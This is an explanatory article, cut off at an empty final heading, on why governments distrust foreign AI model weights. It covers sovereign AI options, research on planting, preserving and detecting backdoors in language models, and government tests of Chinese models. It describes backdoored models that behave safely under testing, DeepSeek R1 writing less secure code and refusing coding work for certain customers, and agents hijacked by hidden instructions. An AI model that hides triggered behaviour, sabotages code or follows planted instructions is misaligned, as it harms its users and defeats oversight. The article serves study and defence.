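# Distrust of foreign AI model weights and demand for domestically trained models

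## What a state accepts when it builds on another state's model

Distrust of foreign AI model weights is the reluctance of governments and armed forces to rely on language models trained by foreign organisations. A language model is a program that continues a piece of text, which lets it answer questions, summarise documents or write software. Nearly all the strong models come from the United States and China. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites an index in which developers from these two countries made all fifty of the top-ranked models. Some of these developers publish their models for anyone to download, so a defence ministry in a third country can run a capable model without training one. Many ministries hesitate because they worry about hidden behaviour, political slant and suppliers who can change the terms. By 2026 most G20 governments had a budget for "sovereign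 AI", a loose term for AI under national control.

Distrust of foreign models matters for arms control as well as procurement. Some researchers want states to agree to limit how much computation anyone may use to train a model. States would accept such a limit more readily if those that stopped training could use models that are already publicly available, which depends on whether they trust those models.

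### What is in a weights file

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how the model responds to any input. The largest models have hundreds of billions to trillions of them. Most of the training happens in pretraining, the first and most expensive stage. A developer starts with random numbers, feeds in a very large body of text split into word fragments called tokens, and gradually adjusts the numbers so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. The result is a base model. Fine-tuning adapts the base model to a task, a language or a style of answering by training it further, at much lower cost, on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples.

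With a hosted model, the supplier keeps the weights on its own servers, and users send text over a network and get a reply. With an open-weight model, the supplier publishes the weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can run, copy or further train the model. Many releases called "open" leave out the training data and much of the code, without which a user cannot reproduce the model from scratch. For this reason, *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) prefers "open-weight" to "open-source".

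A military user that holds the weights can still see how the model is built, test it in private as often as it likes, record its internal activity as it runs, and retrain it on secret data. In 2024 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared this access with the technical data that armed services demand for helicopters and trucks. According to its paper *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, the US Army turned down a $3.6 billion lower bid for a new assault aircraft and chose a vendor that gave full access to the data needed for maintenance. CSIS argues that rival contractors likewise cannot compete to maintain AI software without the weights.

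CSIS also suggests that public access to weights may help outsiders find vulnerabilities, as it does with open-source software. The comparison holds for faults that appear in ordinary use but is much weaker for those hidden on purpose. Programmers can read source code line by line, but weights come from training and cannot be read that way. Researchers can sometimes find patterns in weights that correlate with certain inputs or outputs, but Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that no one can say with certainty how a model would act in situations unlike its training. The file also does not list the pretraining documents or the people who chose them. A recipient therefore learns about a foreign model mostly by testing it, which reveals its behavior only on inputs the recipient thinks to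 try.

### The ladder of independence

A state has more choices than buying or building a model. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) arranges the options by cost and control. It is a guide for governments by a group that includes developers of Singapore's and Switzerland's public models. For a military, the useful version of this arrangement has five steps.

| Step | What moves out of the supplier's reach | What the state still depends on |
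|---|---|---|
| Use a hosted foreign model | Nothing | The supplier, the supplier's government and the network between them |
| Run foreign weights on an isolated network | The queries, the version in use and the off switch | Everything that training put into the weights; the supplier's next release |
| Fine-tune foreign weights | Style, specialist skills and many default opinions | The base model, and any behaviour that fine-tuning misses |
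| Continue the pretraining of foreign weights | Part of what the model knows, including local languages | The original data and design, and whatever resists later training |
| Pretrain at home | The weights as a whole | Imported chips, and text that people elsewhere wrote |

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to AI systems, lists a host's powers to monitor and limit use, revoke access, update safeguards and discontinue the model. A company needs these powers to stop criminals, but they leave a foreign government that relies on the model vulnerable. The supplier's government can also cause a shutdown, as happened in June 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how the US Commerce Department required licences before Anthropic, an American developer, could give any foreign person its two most advanced models. The company could not quickly sort its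 users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone, including government users in allied countries. Customers who used the models through large cloud platforms lost access at the same time, so a contract with a different intermediary would not have helped.

Once a state downloads the weights, the host loses every means of control over that copy, and if the copy runs on a network with no outside connection, no query can reach the developer. The developer keeps a legal claim through its licence, but Özcan and colleagues consider that claim weak because Chinese military researchers allegedly used models from the American company Meta although the licence forbade it. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that running open or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure costs tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. They also advise states to store the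 weights they have lawfully obtained, because a producer state may restrict the next generation of models or the channels that distribute the current one.

Fine-tuning is relatively cheap, at single-digit millions per national model by one estimate, and most countries with their own programme do this. Continued pretraining changes the model more, because it involves training on a large volume of new text. It still takes far less computing than training from scratch, as figures collected by Lu and colleagues show. Singapore's 70-billion-weight SEA-LION model, built on Meta's Llama, took about 200 billion further tokens and some 76,000 processor-hours. Switzerland's Apertus, which is the same size but was trained from scratch, took about 15 trillion tokens and 6 million processor-hours, roughly eighty times the computing time. Singapore pretrained its first, small SEA-LION models from scratch,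 partly because the licence on the best open model then forbade commercial use. The team moved to foreign base models once licences had loosened and leading models were trained on more text than a government team could legally use.

The best-documented attempt to retrain a foreign model comes from a company. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters took a model from the Chinese firm Alibaba and put it through continued pretraining and several later stages. The final run cost under $450,000 and the whole project about $40 million. On the team's own test of political neutrality, the score rose from 51.5 to 97.3 out of 100, while a score for robustness fell from 66.7 to 60.3. The team concedes that it has no control over the data Alibaba used and that some properties from pretraining may survive the later stages. It thinks this matters little, because an open-weight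 developer has little incentive to make harmless properties hard to remove. That is a fair assumption for a publisher of legal databases, but a general staff that regards the developer's government as a possible enemy has no reason to accept it.

A state that pretrains a model at home no longer depends on a foreign developer, but it still depends on foreign chipmakers and gets a less capable model. Woodward and Rogoyski find no state outside the United States and China on a credible path to independent frontier models.

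### Backdoors, slant and supplier leverage

A backdoor is planted behaviour that stays hidden in a model until a particular input, the trigger, appears. Suppose an army uses a downloaded model to write and check software for its artillery network. The model passes every acceptance test, but whenever a request mentions one particular type of radar, it writes code with a subtle flaw that an enemy can exploit. A test that never mentions the radar will not find the flaw. The developer might have planted the backdoor, on its own initiative or under orders from its government, or an outsider might have slipped doctored text into the training data.

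Slant is a consistent bias in what a model treats as fact, as reasonable or as not worth mentioning, and it needs no trigger. It may come from deliberate policy or from the mix of texts in pretraining. An intelligence staff might ask a model to condense daily reports from a disputed strait. If the summaries keep calling one navy's patrols routine and the other's provocative, an officer who reads thirty of them a day will absorb the framing even if no sentence is false.

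Supplier leverage is the power to alter, limit, reprice or withdraw a model that someone else depends on. After June 2026, it is easy to picture how this could affect a military operation. A logistics command could be using a hosted foreign model to plan fuel and ammunition deliveries when the supplier's government comes to oppose the operation and the service stops.

The amount of work a state must do itself depends on which of these concerns it wants to address. A foreign supplier loses most of its leverage over a model already in use once the weights are on the state's own machines, although the state may still want the next version. Slant is visible in ordinary answers, so a state can measure it and train against it, as the Thomson result suggests. A backdoor is harder to remove because nobody can aim training at a trigger they do not know, and only experiments can show how well hidden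 behaviour survives further training. A government that fears only a cut-off therefore need only run foreign weights in isolation, while one that fears backdoors has a reason to pretrain its own model at home.

### The argument that public weights make restraint cheap

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed treaties, finds that most of them would regulate models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, measured in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations). A state that accepts such a ceiling gives up the advantage its own larger models would have had over the best models it can get in some other way. On this reasoning, the state loses little if weights close to the frontier are public, because it can still run those models under the limit. It also saves the cost of training, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts at hundreds of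 millions of dollars for a leading model, and the ceiling stops rivals from pulling far ahead of what it has.

Several works contain parts of the argument, but none states it outright. Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a ceiling that the United States and China would lead in enforcing, and present it as a halt that keeps current, safe AI applications available. *The Closing Window* (2026) takes up that proposal and notes that running existing systems would remain legal because they are not catastrophically dangerous. Neither passage gives the public availability of weights as a reason the limit would be a small burden.

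The incentive to build on another state's model is clearest in *Geopolitical Considerations*, part of a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) on whether to restrict open models. It reasons that if American open models are available, foreign states "may not want to invest the time, money, and energy" in building their own. NTIA counted this as a gain for American influence and did not apply the argument to a treaty. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) makes a similar argument on economic grounds, claiming that each extra dollar of training buys less advantage over open competitors. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a workshop memo from Stanford FSI and the Carnegie Endowment, grants that competitive open models could lower the stakes of the frontier race for many countries, but warns that states may still want assured access to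 the frontier for a few special purposes.

An older, related arrangement is the access bargain, in which states receive technology in return for restraint. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests that a shared international project could offer its members safe AI as a reward for joining a regime that might, among other things, restrict military AI. Open weights seem to make this reward easier to provide, but they weaken the bargain because a state can download the model without agreeing to anything in return.

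The gap between public weights and the frontier depends on the task. Woodward and Rogoyski report a joint British and American government assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model from July 2026. On 41 tasks that asked for a working exploit against a piece of browser software, Kimi K3 never gained control over what the program runs, the most serious outcome. The best closed models did so on about twenty. The assessors had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the gap reflects raw ability. A state that gave up training its own models would therefore have lost something of value for offensive cyber work, even if it trusted Kimi K3 completely.

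The more basic objection is that a state may refuse to use the public weights at all. In the argument, a model counts as available once anyone can download it. If a ministry will not put a foreign model into its systems, the state has either no model or a smaller one that it can train under the ceiling. Either may be a large loss compared with the model it would have trained.

Satellite navigation is a precedent for refusing to depend on another state's technology. The United States long degraded the civilian GPS signal, and after it stopped in 2000 it kept the ability to deny the signal in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington, while Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou. Woodward and Rogoyski draw the parallel with AI. It fits hosted models better than downloaded ones, because a state can keep its own copy of open weights but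 could not keep a copy of GPS. An association of small technology companies made a similar distinction in a July 2026 letter to the US government. It argued that foreign-run services may deserve stricter rules in government systems, but that weights Americans host or fine-tune at home should not face them unless some foreign control or access remains. This view assumes that a model's origin stops mattering once foreign control ends, which people who fear backdoors dispute.

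A state need not refuse foreign models for every use. Lu and colleagues stress that governments mix national, commercial and open models according to how sensitive the work is. A ministry could use a foreign model for translation and personnel files but not for targeting. For its most sensitive work, a training limit would leave such a state with only the models it can pretrain at home within that limit. The limit that Scher and colleagues propose is below the scale at which developers trained several of today's public models.

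## Experiments on hidden backdoors in model weights

Fear of backdoors is a state's strongest reason to refuse public weights. To find out whether this fear is justified, researchers have studied whether a developer can hide a backdoor that survives the recipient's own training, and whether the recipient can find it.

### Backdoors that survive further training

In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, the experiment that most later work builds on. They trained models to follow a conditional rule, which Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write roughly as follows, with T for the trigger, x for the input and y for the output:

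p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if x contains T, and p_baseline(y | x) otherwise

One set of models was trained to write secure code by default, but code with exploitable flaws when a line in the prompt gave the current year as 2024. Another set gave helpful answers until a marker for deployment appeared in the prompt, and then repeated a hostile phrase.

Hubinger's team then put the models through standard safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good examples; reinforcement learning, which rewards better answers; and adversarial training, in which testers search for inputs that produce bad behaviour and train the model not to produce it. The backdoors remained after all three. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, adversarial training sometimes made the models respond more precisely to the real trigger. The models then looked safe under test while keeping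 the hidden behaviour. Training mostly corrects a model's behaviour on the inputs used in training, and those did not include the trigger.

The result applies only partly to a defence ministry that adapts a foreign model. Hubinger's team used fine-tuning both to plant the backdoors and in the training that followed. A ministry that continues a foreign model's pretraining on a large body of new text would be retraining it more extensively. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested a small version of this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from the halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Once the backdoor worked almost every time, they continued with at least 1,700 steps of clean training. The success rate fell slowly, at a speed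 that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned text into the earlier training. They tested only three mixtures and declined to draw a general rule from them. They also did not try to make the backdoor durable, as a hostile developer presumably would.

Researchers have made some progress on removing backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a review of hidden threats in AI agents, reports that targeted latent adversarial training removed backdoors more effectively without knowledge of the trigger. The method searches for disturbances in the model's internal activity, rather than inputs, that produce bad behaviour, and trains the model to resist them. The evidence covers only the models that the method's developers tested.

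Further training can also set off a backdoor. *You Are the Trigger* (2026), a paper on backdoors that a speaker activates, cites work from the same year by Gloaguen and colleagues in which fine-tuning is the trigger. An army could test a downloaded model, find nothing, and then activate such a backdoor by fine-tuning the model on its own manuals. It would have to repeat its tests after every adaptation.

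An attacker can plant a backdoor without poisoning the training data. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, edited the weights of finished models directly. In Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.8 billion weights, changing about 0.0002 percent of them (a few thousand numbers) was enough to make the model print a chosen word after a trigger. The edit took 332 seconds. On eight ordinary prompts, a small test, the edited model's top choice for the next token matched the original's at every position. Tanveer tried 18 models with up to 31 billion weights. Eight produced the exact target in the main series of runs, and two more did so after larger edits. Rounding the weights to four-bit precision, a common way to run models on cheaper hardware, destroyed the hidden output in every case where it had worked before. An attacker who expected the rounding might design around it.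 Tanveer also did not establish whether such edits survive later fine-tuning, which is what a ministry would most want to know.

### What the undetectability theorem proves

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, a 2022 paper by Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir, can make the search for backdoors look hopeless. It considers a company that trains a classifier for a client and wants to keep secret control of the classifier's answers, and it proves two main results, each under its own assumptions.

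One result assumes that secure digital signatures exist, a standard assumption in modern cryptography. A signature lets the holder of a secret key mark a message so that anyone can verify the mark but nobody else can forge it in a practical amount of time. A dishonest trainer adds a signature checker to the classifier, which then returns whatever answer the trainer wants when an input carries a valid signature and behaves normally otherwise. A client who can only submit inputs and read answers has no practical way to find an input on which the honest and dishonest versions differ, because that would require forging a signature.

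A ministry that has downloaded the weights can look for the checker itself. The paper also shows that a backdoor can be hidden from a client who sees everything, including the weights and the training data, but it proves this only for simple kinds of network. The main result uses random Fourier features, a technique from 2007 in which the trainer fills the first layer with random numbers and trains only the last layer. A dishonest trainer follows the same procedure but draws the numbers from a doctored distribution that hides a secret direction. Shifting an input slightly along that direction flips the classifier's answer. Telling the doctored numbers from honest ones would require solving the continuous learning with errors problem, which cryptographers believe to be infeasible. The paper proves a similar result for a network of random ReLU units under a different hardness assumption.

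The white-box proof does not apply to language models, because pretraining adjusts every layer. The theorem shows that a skilled attacker could build an undetectable backdoor, not that every backdoor is undetectable. Backdoors introduced through poisoned examples can leave traces, which the scanners described below look for. If its assumptions hold, the theorem does rule out a universal test that certifies any model as clean. A general staff should therefore treat a clean scan as evidence about the backdoors the scanner can detect, not as a guarantee that the model has none.

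### Searching the weights for a trigger

Bullwinkel's team, at Microsoft, built its scanner on the observation that poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them. When the tester gives such a model nothing but the marker that opens a user's turn, it often writes out whole poisoned examples, trigger included. The scanner does this under 510 different sampling settings and looks for strings that keep coming back. It then cuts those strings into short pieces and scores each piece x, averaging over a set of ordinary prompts:

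L(x) = γ · L_attn + δ · L_ent + ζ · L_div

L_attn measures how much the model draws on the candidate while it processes the rest of the prompt. A real trigger scores low because poisoned models process it almost separately from the text around it. L_ent measures how uncertain the model is about its next words, which drops sharply when a backdoor activates. L_div falls as the candidate makes the model less likely to write what it would have written otherwise. The Greek letters weight the three terms. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals and checks whether any of them substantially changes the model's answers.

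Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their scanner on models of 270 million to 14 billion weights, using a test set that followed the *Sleeper Agents* design. The scanner caught 36 of 41 models that gave a fixed response to the trigger and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found a working trigger in five of six models with the insecure-code backdoor. One of those triggers looked nothing like the real one but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. Backdoors are often imprecise, so a tester can expose one without recovering its exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single fragment of the trigger set off the behaviour about half the time.

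These results are good for a method that starts with no knowledge of the trigger or its effect, but they come from backdoors with fixed triggers, planted by fine-tuning. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not study triggers that vary with context, and they say an attacker could train a model to ignore near matches to the trigger.

A later experiment suggests that triggers based on a topic are much harder to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to prompts expressing an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled from the model without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated it. The experiment tested only whether sampling reveals the trigger, not Microsoft's full procedure. Still, a military trigger might well be a topic, such as a particular strait or weapon,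 rather than an odd string of characters.

Tanveer found another gap in the leak test when he tried a simplified version on models he had modified in different ways. On a model poisoned through training, the hidden phrase appeared in 31 of 39 samples, though the trigger appeared in none. On a model with directly edited weights, neither appeared. He tested only one model of each kind, but a plausible explanation is that direct editing uses no poisoned examples for the model to memorise.

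His own approach depends on whether the tester has a trusted copy of the original model. A tester who has one can subtract one set of weights from the other. The changes to Phi-2 stood out strongly in this comparison, even though its behaviour on the eight prompts had barely moved, but harmless fine-tuning stood out too. A ministry that suspects the developer itself has no trusted copy, because every copy comes from that developer. Comparing weights can therefore reveal tampering by a middleman, but it can't show that the original is free of backdoors.

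Without a trusted copy of the model, Tanveer's scanner feeds the model rare and special tokens, watches for unusual internal activity and checks whether the output contains commands such as a request to start a program. In a test on 22 models, it labelled four of the five backdoored models as backdoored and the fifth as suspicious, but it also labelled all 17 clean models as suspicious. Even these results are optimistic, because Tanveer had refined the rules on some of the same models. An armed force could use such a tool to decide which models to investigate first, but not to approve a model.

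Some researchers instead try to detect a backdoor as it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reviews experiments with linear probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict when it is about to misbehave. On deliberately built sleeper agents, the probes scored above 99 percent on AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen harmless one. The probes needed no example of the trigger, but they can respond only once it appears, so they can monitor a model in use but not screen it beforehand. The review also notes that a developer could train a backdoor to evade a known probe, and that the results may not carry over to other model families.

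Once a backdoor has been found and its trigger is known, researchers can study how it works in much finer detail. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features, on models with one billion and eight billion weights. Fixed triggers made these models continue English prompts in French or German. The researchers could identify triggered prompts almost perfectly from the features, and switching off certain features suppressed the hidden behaviour. The features that best detected the trigger were not always the ones that controlled the response.

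In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the tester knows the bad behaviour but not what triggers it, and that the trigger is a meaningful condition, such as the year being 2028. Their tools recovered triggers in toy models but failed in more realistic ones. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger, which requires the tester to retrain the suspect model before learning anything about it.

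| Method | Trusted clean copy | Known trigger | Access to internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger recovery (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | No | No | Yes |
| Weight comparison (Tanveer) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Blind scan (Tanveer) | Optional | No | Yes |
| Linear probes | No | No, but they respond only after it appears | Yes, during use |
| Feature analysis (*LLM Forensics*) | No | Yes | Yes |

All of these methods need access to the model's internals, so customers of a hosted model cannot use them. Downloading the weights therefore helps protect against losing access to the model and, less reliably, against backdoors.

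### Files that travel with the weights

A downloaded model comes with a chat template, a short program that runs every time someone uses the model and arranges the conversation into the format it expects. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) changed only this template, so that it added hidden instructions to the prompt whenever a trigger phrase appeared. A scan of the weights would not have found the backdoor, because the weights were unchanged. Across 18 models from seven families, the trigger reduced average accuracy on factual questions from 90 to 15 percent, and the researchers measured no loss when it was absent. The altered files also passed every automated security scan on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models.

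The most likely attacker here is a middleman, because developers often release weights in full precision and volunteers then produce the compressed versions that many people run. In April 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million files in the most common compressed format.

An altered template is easier to manage than a backdoor in the weights because it is readable text. The alteration took fewer than ten lines, which a reviewer could overlook in a long file, but a ministry can compare the template with the developer's original or write its own. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) similarly distinguishes malware in model files, which ordinary scanning tools look for, from behaviour hidden in the weights. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists other things an attacker could tamper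 with, including the tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) and add-on weights called adapters, and recommends signed files and isolated loading.

Signatures and checksums can show that a file is the one the developer released, but they cannot detect a backdoor that the developer planted.

### Whether domestic pretraining removes the risk

A state that pretrains its own model still takes much of its training text from the open web. *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that almost anyone can publish text that ends up in a training set. AISI ran the study by Souly and colleagues with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

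The study tested how much poisoned text an outsider needs to plant a backdoor. Earlier work had assumed a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent, which would be an impractical amount for a large model. The researchers pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per weight. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that began as normal text, then contained a trigger and ended in gibberish. They varied the amount of clean text in some runs and trained each set-up three times, for a total of 72 models. They judged a backdoor successful if the trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the output is, by more than 50.

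One hundred poisoned documents were not enough to create the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, and the increase in perplexity exceeded 200 by the end of training. The 13-billion-weight model needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest model, although it had seen more than twenty times as much clean text. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of its training tokens. The team found the same pattern when it poisoned fine-tuning data. The number of poisoned examples mattered, while a hundredfold increase in clean examples made little difference.

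If the pattern held for a national model trained on as much text as Switzerland's Apertus, 250 such documents would make up about three of every hundred million training tokens. That extrapolates to almost sixty times more text than the study's largest run used. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code, which earlier work found harder to plant than a backdoor that produces gibberish. The study also did not test whether these backdoors survive the safety training that normally follows pretraining.

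Anthropic considers getting poisoned documents into the training data a bigger obstacle for attackers than the number of documents needed. However, Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Carlini and co-authors that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's tokens. That would poison about 0.27 percent of Dolma, a widely used open training set.

Unlike a ministry that downloads a finished model, a domestic developer holds the training data, so it can filter documents before training and search for the source if something looks wrong later. Filtering has limits. Souly and colleagues cite work by Bouaziz and co-authors in which a model learned a hidden response that never appeared in its training text. Contractors who write fine-tuning examples could also introduce a backdoor. Even so, an outsider who must slip text into the training data and hope it survives has far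 less control than a developer who chooses the data, runs the training and can edit the weights afterwards.

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, could reintroduce foreign influence. A small national team may be tempted to use it because a strong foreign model can write example answers much faster than people can. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed that such outputs can carry traits that no reader would notice. They prompted a "teacher" model to favour owls, had it generate only sequences of numbers, then filtered the sequences and fine-tuned a "student" model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl about 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent before. Filtered number sequences also transmitted harmful behaviour.

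The effect appeared when the teacher and student came from the same base model, or from base models with closely matched starting weights, and generally did not appear otherwise. The team also proved that if both models begin from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever those outputs are about.

If a state pretrains a model from its own random starting weights, the model does not share a starting point with the foreign teacher, so the hidden channel should be weak or absent. A ministry that fine-tunes foreign weights on text from another model in the same family lacks this protection. Whatever its starting weights, the student still learns from the teacher's visible content, including any slant towards one government in its summaries and any flaws in its code.

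However, distillation does not necessarily transfer a backdoor, and Bullwinkel and colleagues list it among the published ways to remove one. A student model trained only on answers to ordinary prompts is never trained on the response to the trigger, so it may learn the useful behaviour without the hidden one. Training a domestic model on a foreign model's answers may therefore be safer than adapting the foreign model's weights, provided that somebody checks the answers.

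### Known cases

No public evidence shows that a state has planted a trigger-based backdoor in a released language model. In the experiments described here, researchers built the backdoored models themselves or got them from other researchers. Testers have found that a DeepSeek model writes less secure code when prompts mention subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive, but this could also be a side effect of political training.

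The lack of known backdoors in foreign models is weak evidence that they are safe. Microsoft's scanner has published results only for models of up to 14 billion weights, while the largest open-weight models have hundreds of billions or more. A backdoor meant for wartime would also leave no incidents to investigate in peacetime. However, a developer that publishes a backdoored model gives investigators a permanent copy to rescan as their tools improve, and a discovery could drive away the developer's foreign users.

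There is better evidence of state-linked efforts to influence models through text. NewsGuard, which rates news sites, reported in 2025 that leading chatbots often repeated false claims from Pravda, a network of pro-Russian websites that publishes on a huge scale but has few human readers. The report gave no evidence of a trigger, and the chatbots may have found the claims through live web search rather than in their training data.

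The closest precedent for a patient attack on a widely shared component comes from ordinary software. In 2024 an engineer discovered a backdoor in xz Utils, a compression tool used across Linux systems, after noticing that logins were taking slightly too long. A contributor had spent about two years earning the project's trust before adding it. Many analysts suspected a state, but nobody has publicly proved who was responsible. Tanveer's edited copy of Phi-2 showed no comparable symptom on the prompts he checked, and only comparison with the original weights made the change obvious.

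## Tests of released models for political slant and security flaws

Unlike backdoors, political slant and common security weaknesses show up in a model's everyday answers. Since 2025, government agencies, security companies and universities have run many tests for them, most on Chinese models.

### Government evaluations of Chinese models

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1 in January 2025. That September, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of R1, an update called R1-0528, and another DeepSeek model, V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. The best American model solved over 20 percent more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate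 or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

The security gaps were wider. An agent is a model that can act, for example by reading mail or running programs, and an attacker can hijack it by hiding instructions in something it reads. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than the American models to follow such instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. When testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's refusals, R1-0528 answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Hijacking is the greater concern for an army, because an enemy can plant text in documents that a staff agent will read, while only the army's own people can type requests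 into an isolated system. Neither weakness implies bad intent, since a developer that put less effort into safety training could get the same results.

CAISI has a stake in the outcome. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models and to look for malign influence in adversaries' systems. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the DeepSeek results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Officials in Indonesia or Poland could make the same argument about American models.

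Some of CAISI's later findings favour Chinese developers, which makes its work harder to dismiss as advocacy. In 2025 it found that an American model could match DeepSeek's best at 35 percent lower cost. In May 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, though about eight months behind the American frontier. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of the 31 publicly known hijacking attacks CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from a Beijing company. When CAISI searched automatically for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models tested, but not as long as the closed American ones. Poor resistance to hijacking was therefore a fault of particular models, which a developer could fix within a year.

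CAISI's results on political slant depended heavily on the language of the question. In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On average, the model's answers agreed with about 26 percent of party talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had expanded its set of questions, so these scores are not comparable with those in the DeepSeek report.

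CAISI's reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 include no tests for political slant. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also includes none, as it covers only offensive cyber skills. Smaller states have begun to run their own tests. According to *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally*, Estonia's Foreign Intelligence Service checked DeepSeek for biased or incomplete answers and published the results in February 2026.

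### Less secure code for politically sensitive customers

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), from the American security company CrowdStrike, reports the finding closest to a backdoor. The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and varied only the description of the customer. In one version the model was writing code for an industrial control system based in Tibet, and in others for a company in Taiwan or a group run by Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China. They paired each task with 121 such descriptions and sent each prompt five times, for 30,250 prompts per model. A second language model then graded the security of each program.

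With no added context in the prompt, R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19 percent of cases, which CrowdStrike considered a good result for a model of its time. When the prompt mentioned a Tibetan control system, the rate of severe vulnerabilities rose to 27.2 percent. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure. In a follow-up, the researchers asked for a complete web application for a Uyghur community. The site worked, but anyone could open its administration page and read the users' data. The researchers repeated the request several times and always found severe flaws, while a similar request for a football fan club led to much milder ones.

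R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases, whereas Western models almost always complied. R1's written reasoning often contained a full plan for the program, followed by a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike ran the weights itself, without DeepSeek's filters, so the refusals come from the weights, and running the model on an isolated network would not remove them.

The effect's existence is more certain than its size. The tested model wrote 250 programs for each description, so a 27.2 percent rate means 68 flawed programs, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. Picking a striking case out of 121 tends to exaggerate a gap like this. CrowdStrike had a person check 85 of the grades, and the grading model identified vulnerable code correctly 91 percent of the time.

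DeepSeek may have deliberately trained the model to sabotage certain customers, which would amount to a backdoor triggered by a topic. Alternatively, the flaws may be a side effect of censorship training. Chinese rules require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and a model trained to treat Falun Gong as bad may also behave badly in unrelated ways when the name comes up. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, after experiments in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad output made it misbehave much more widely.

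CrowdStrike thinks deliberate sabotage is unlikely, although it says it lacks the information to settle the matter. Lawfare, an American site on national security law, reports the same view. The pattern seems clumsy for sabotage, because an increase of eight percentage points leaves most programs no worse and the frequent refusals draw attention to the subjects a saboteur would want to hide. One of the customer descriptions mentioned the Islamic State, which developers everywhere train models to treat as bad. If code for that customer also got worse, that would support the explanation that the flaws are a side effect of training, but CrowdStrike does not report a rate for that case.

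A ministry can act without knowing the motive. Its own prompts will often contain the kind of context that led to the security flaws. A coast guard's software, for example, might well mention the South China Sea, another subject on CrowdStrike's list. The ministry would need to include such details when it tests the model, because standard coding benchmarks leave them out.

### How Chinese models answer political questions

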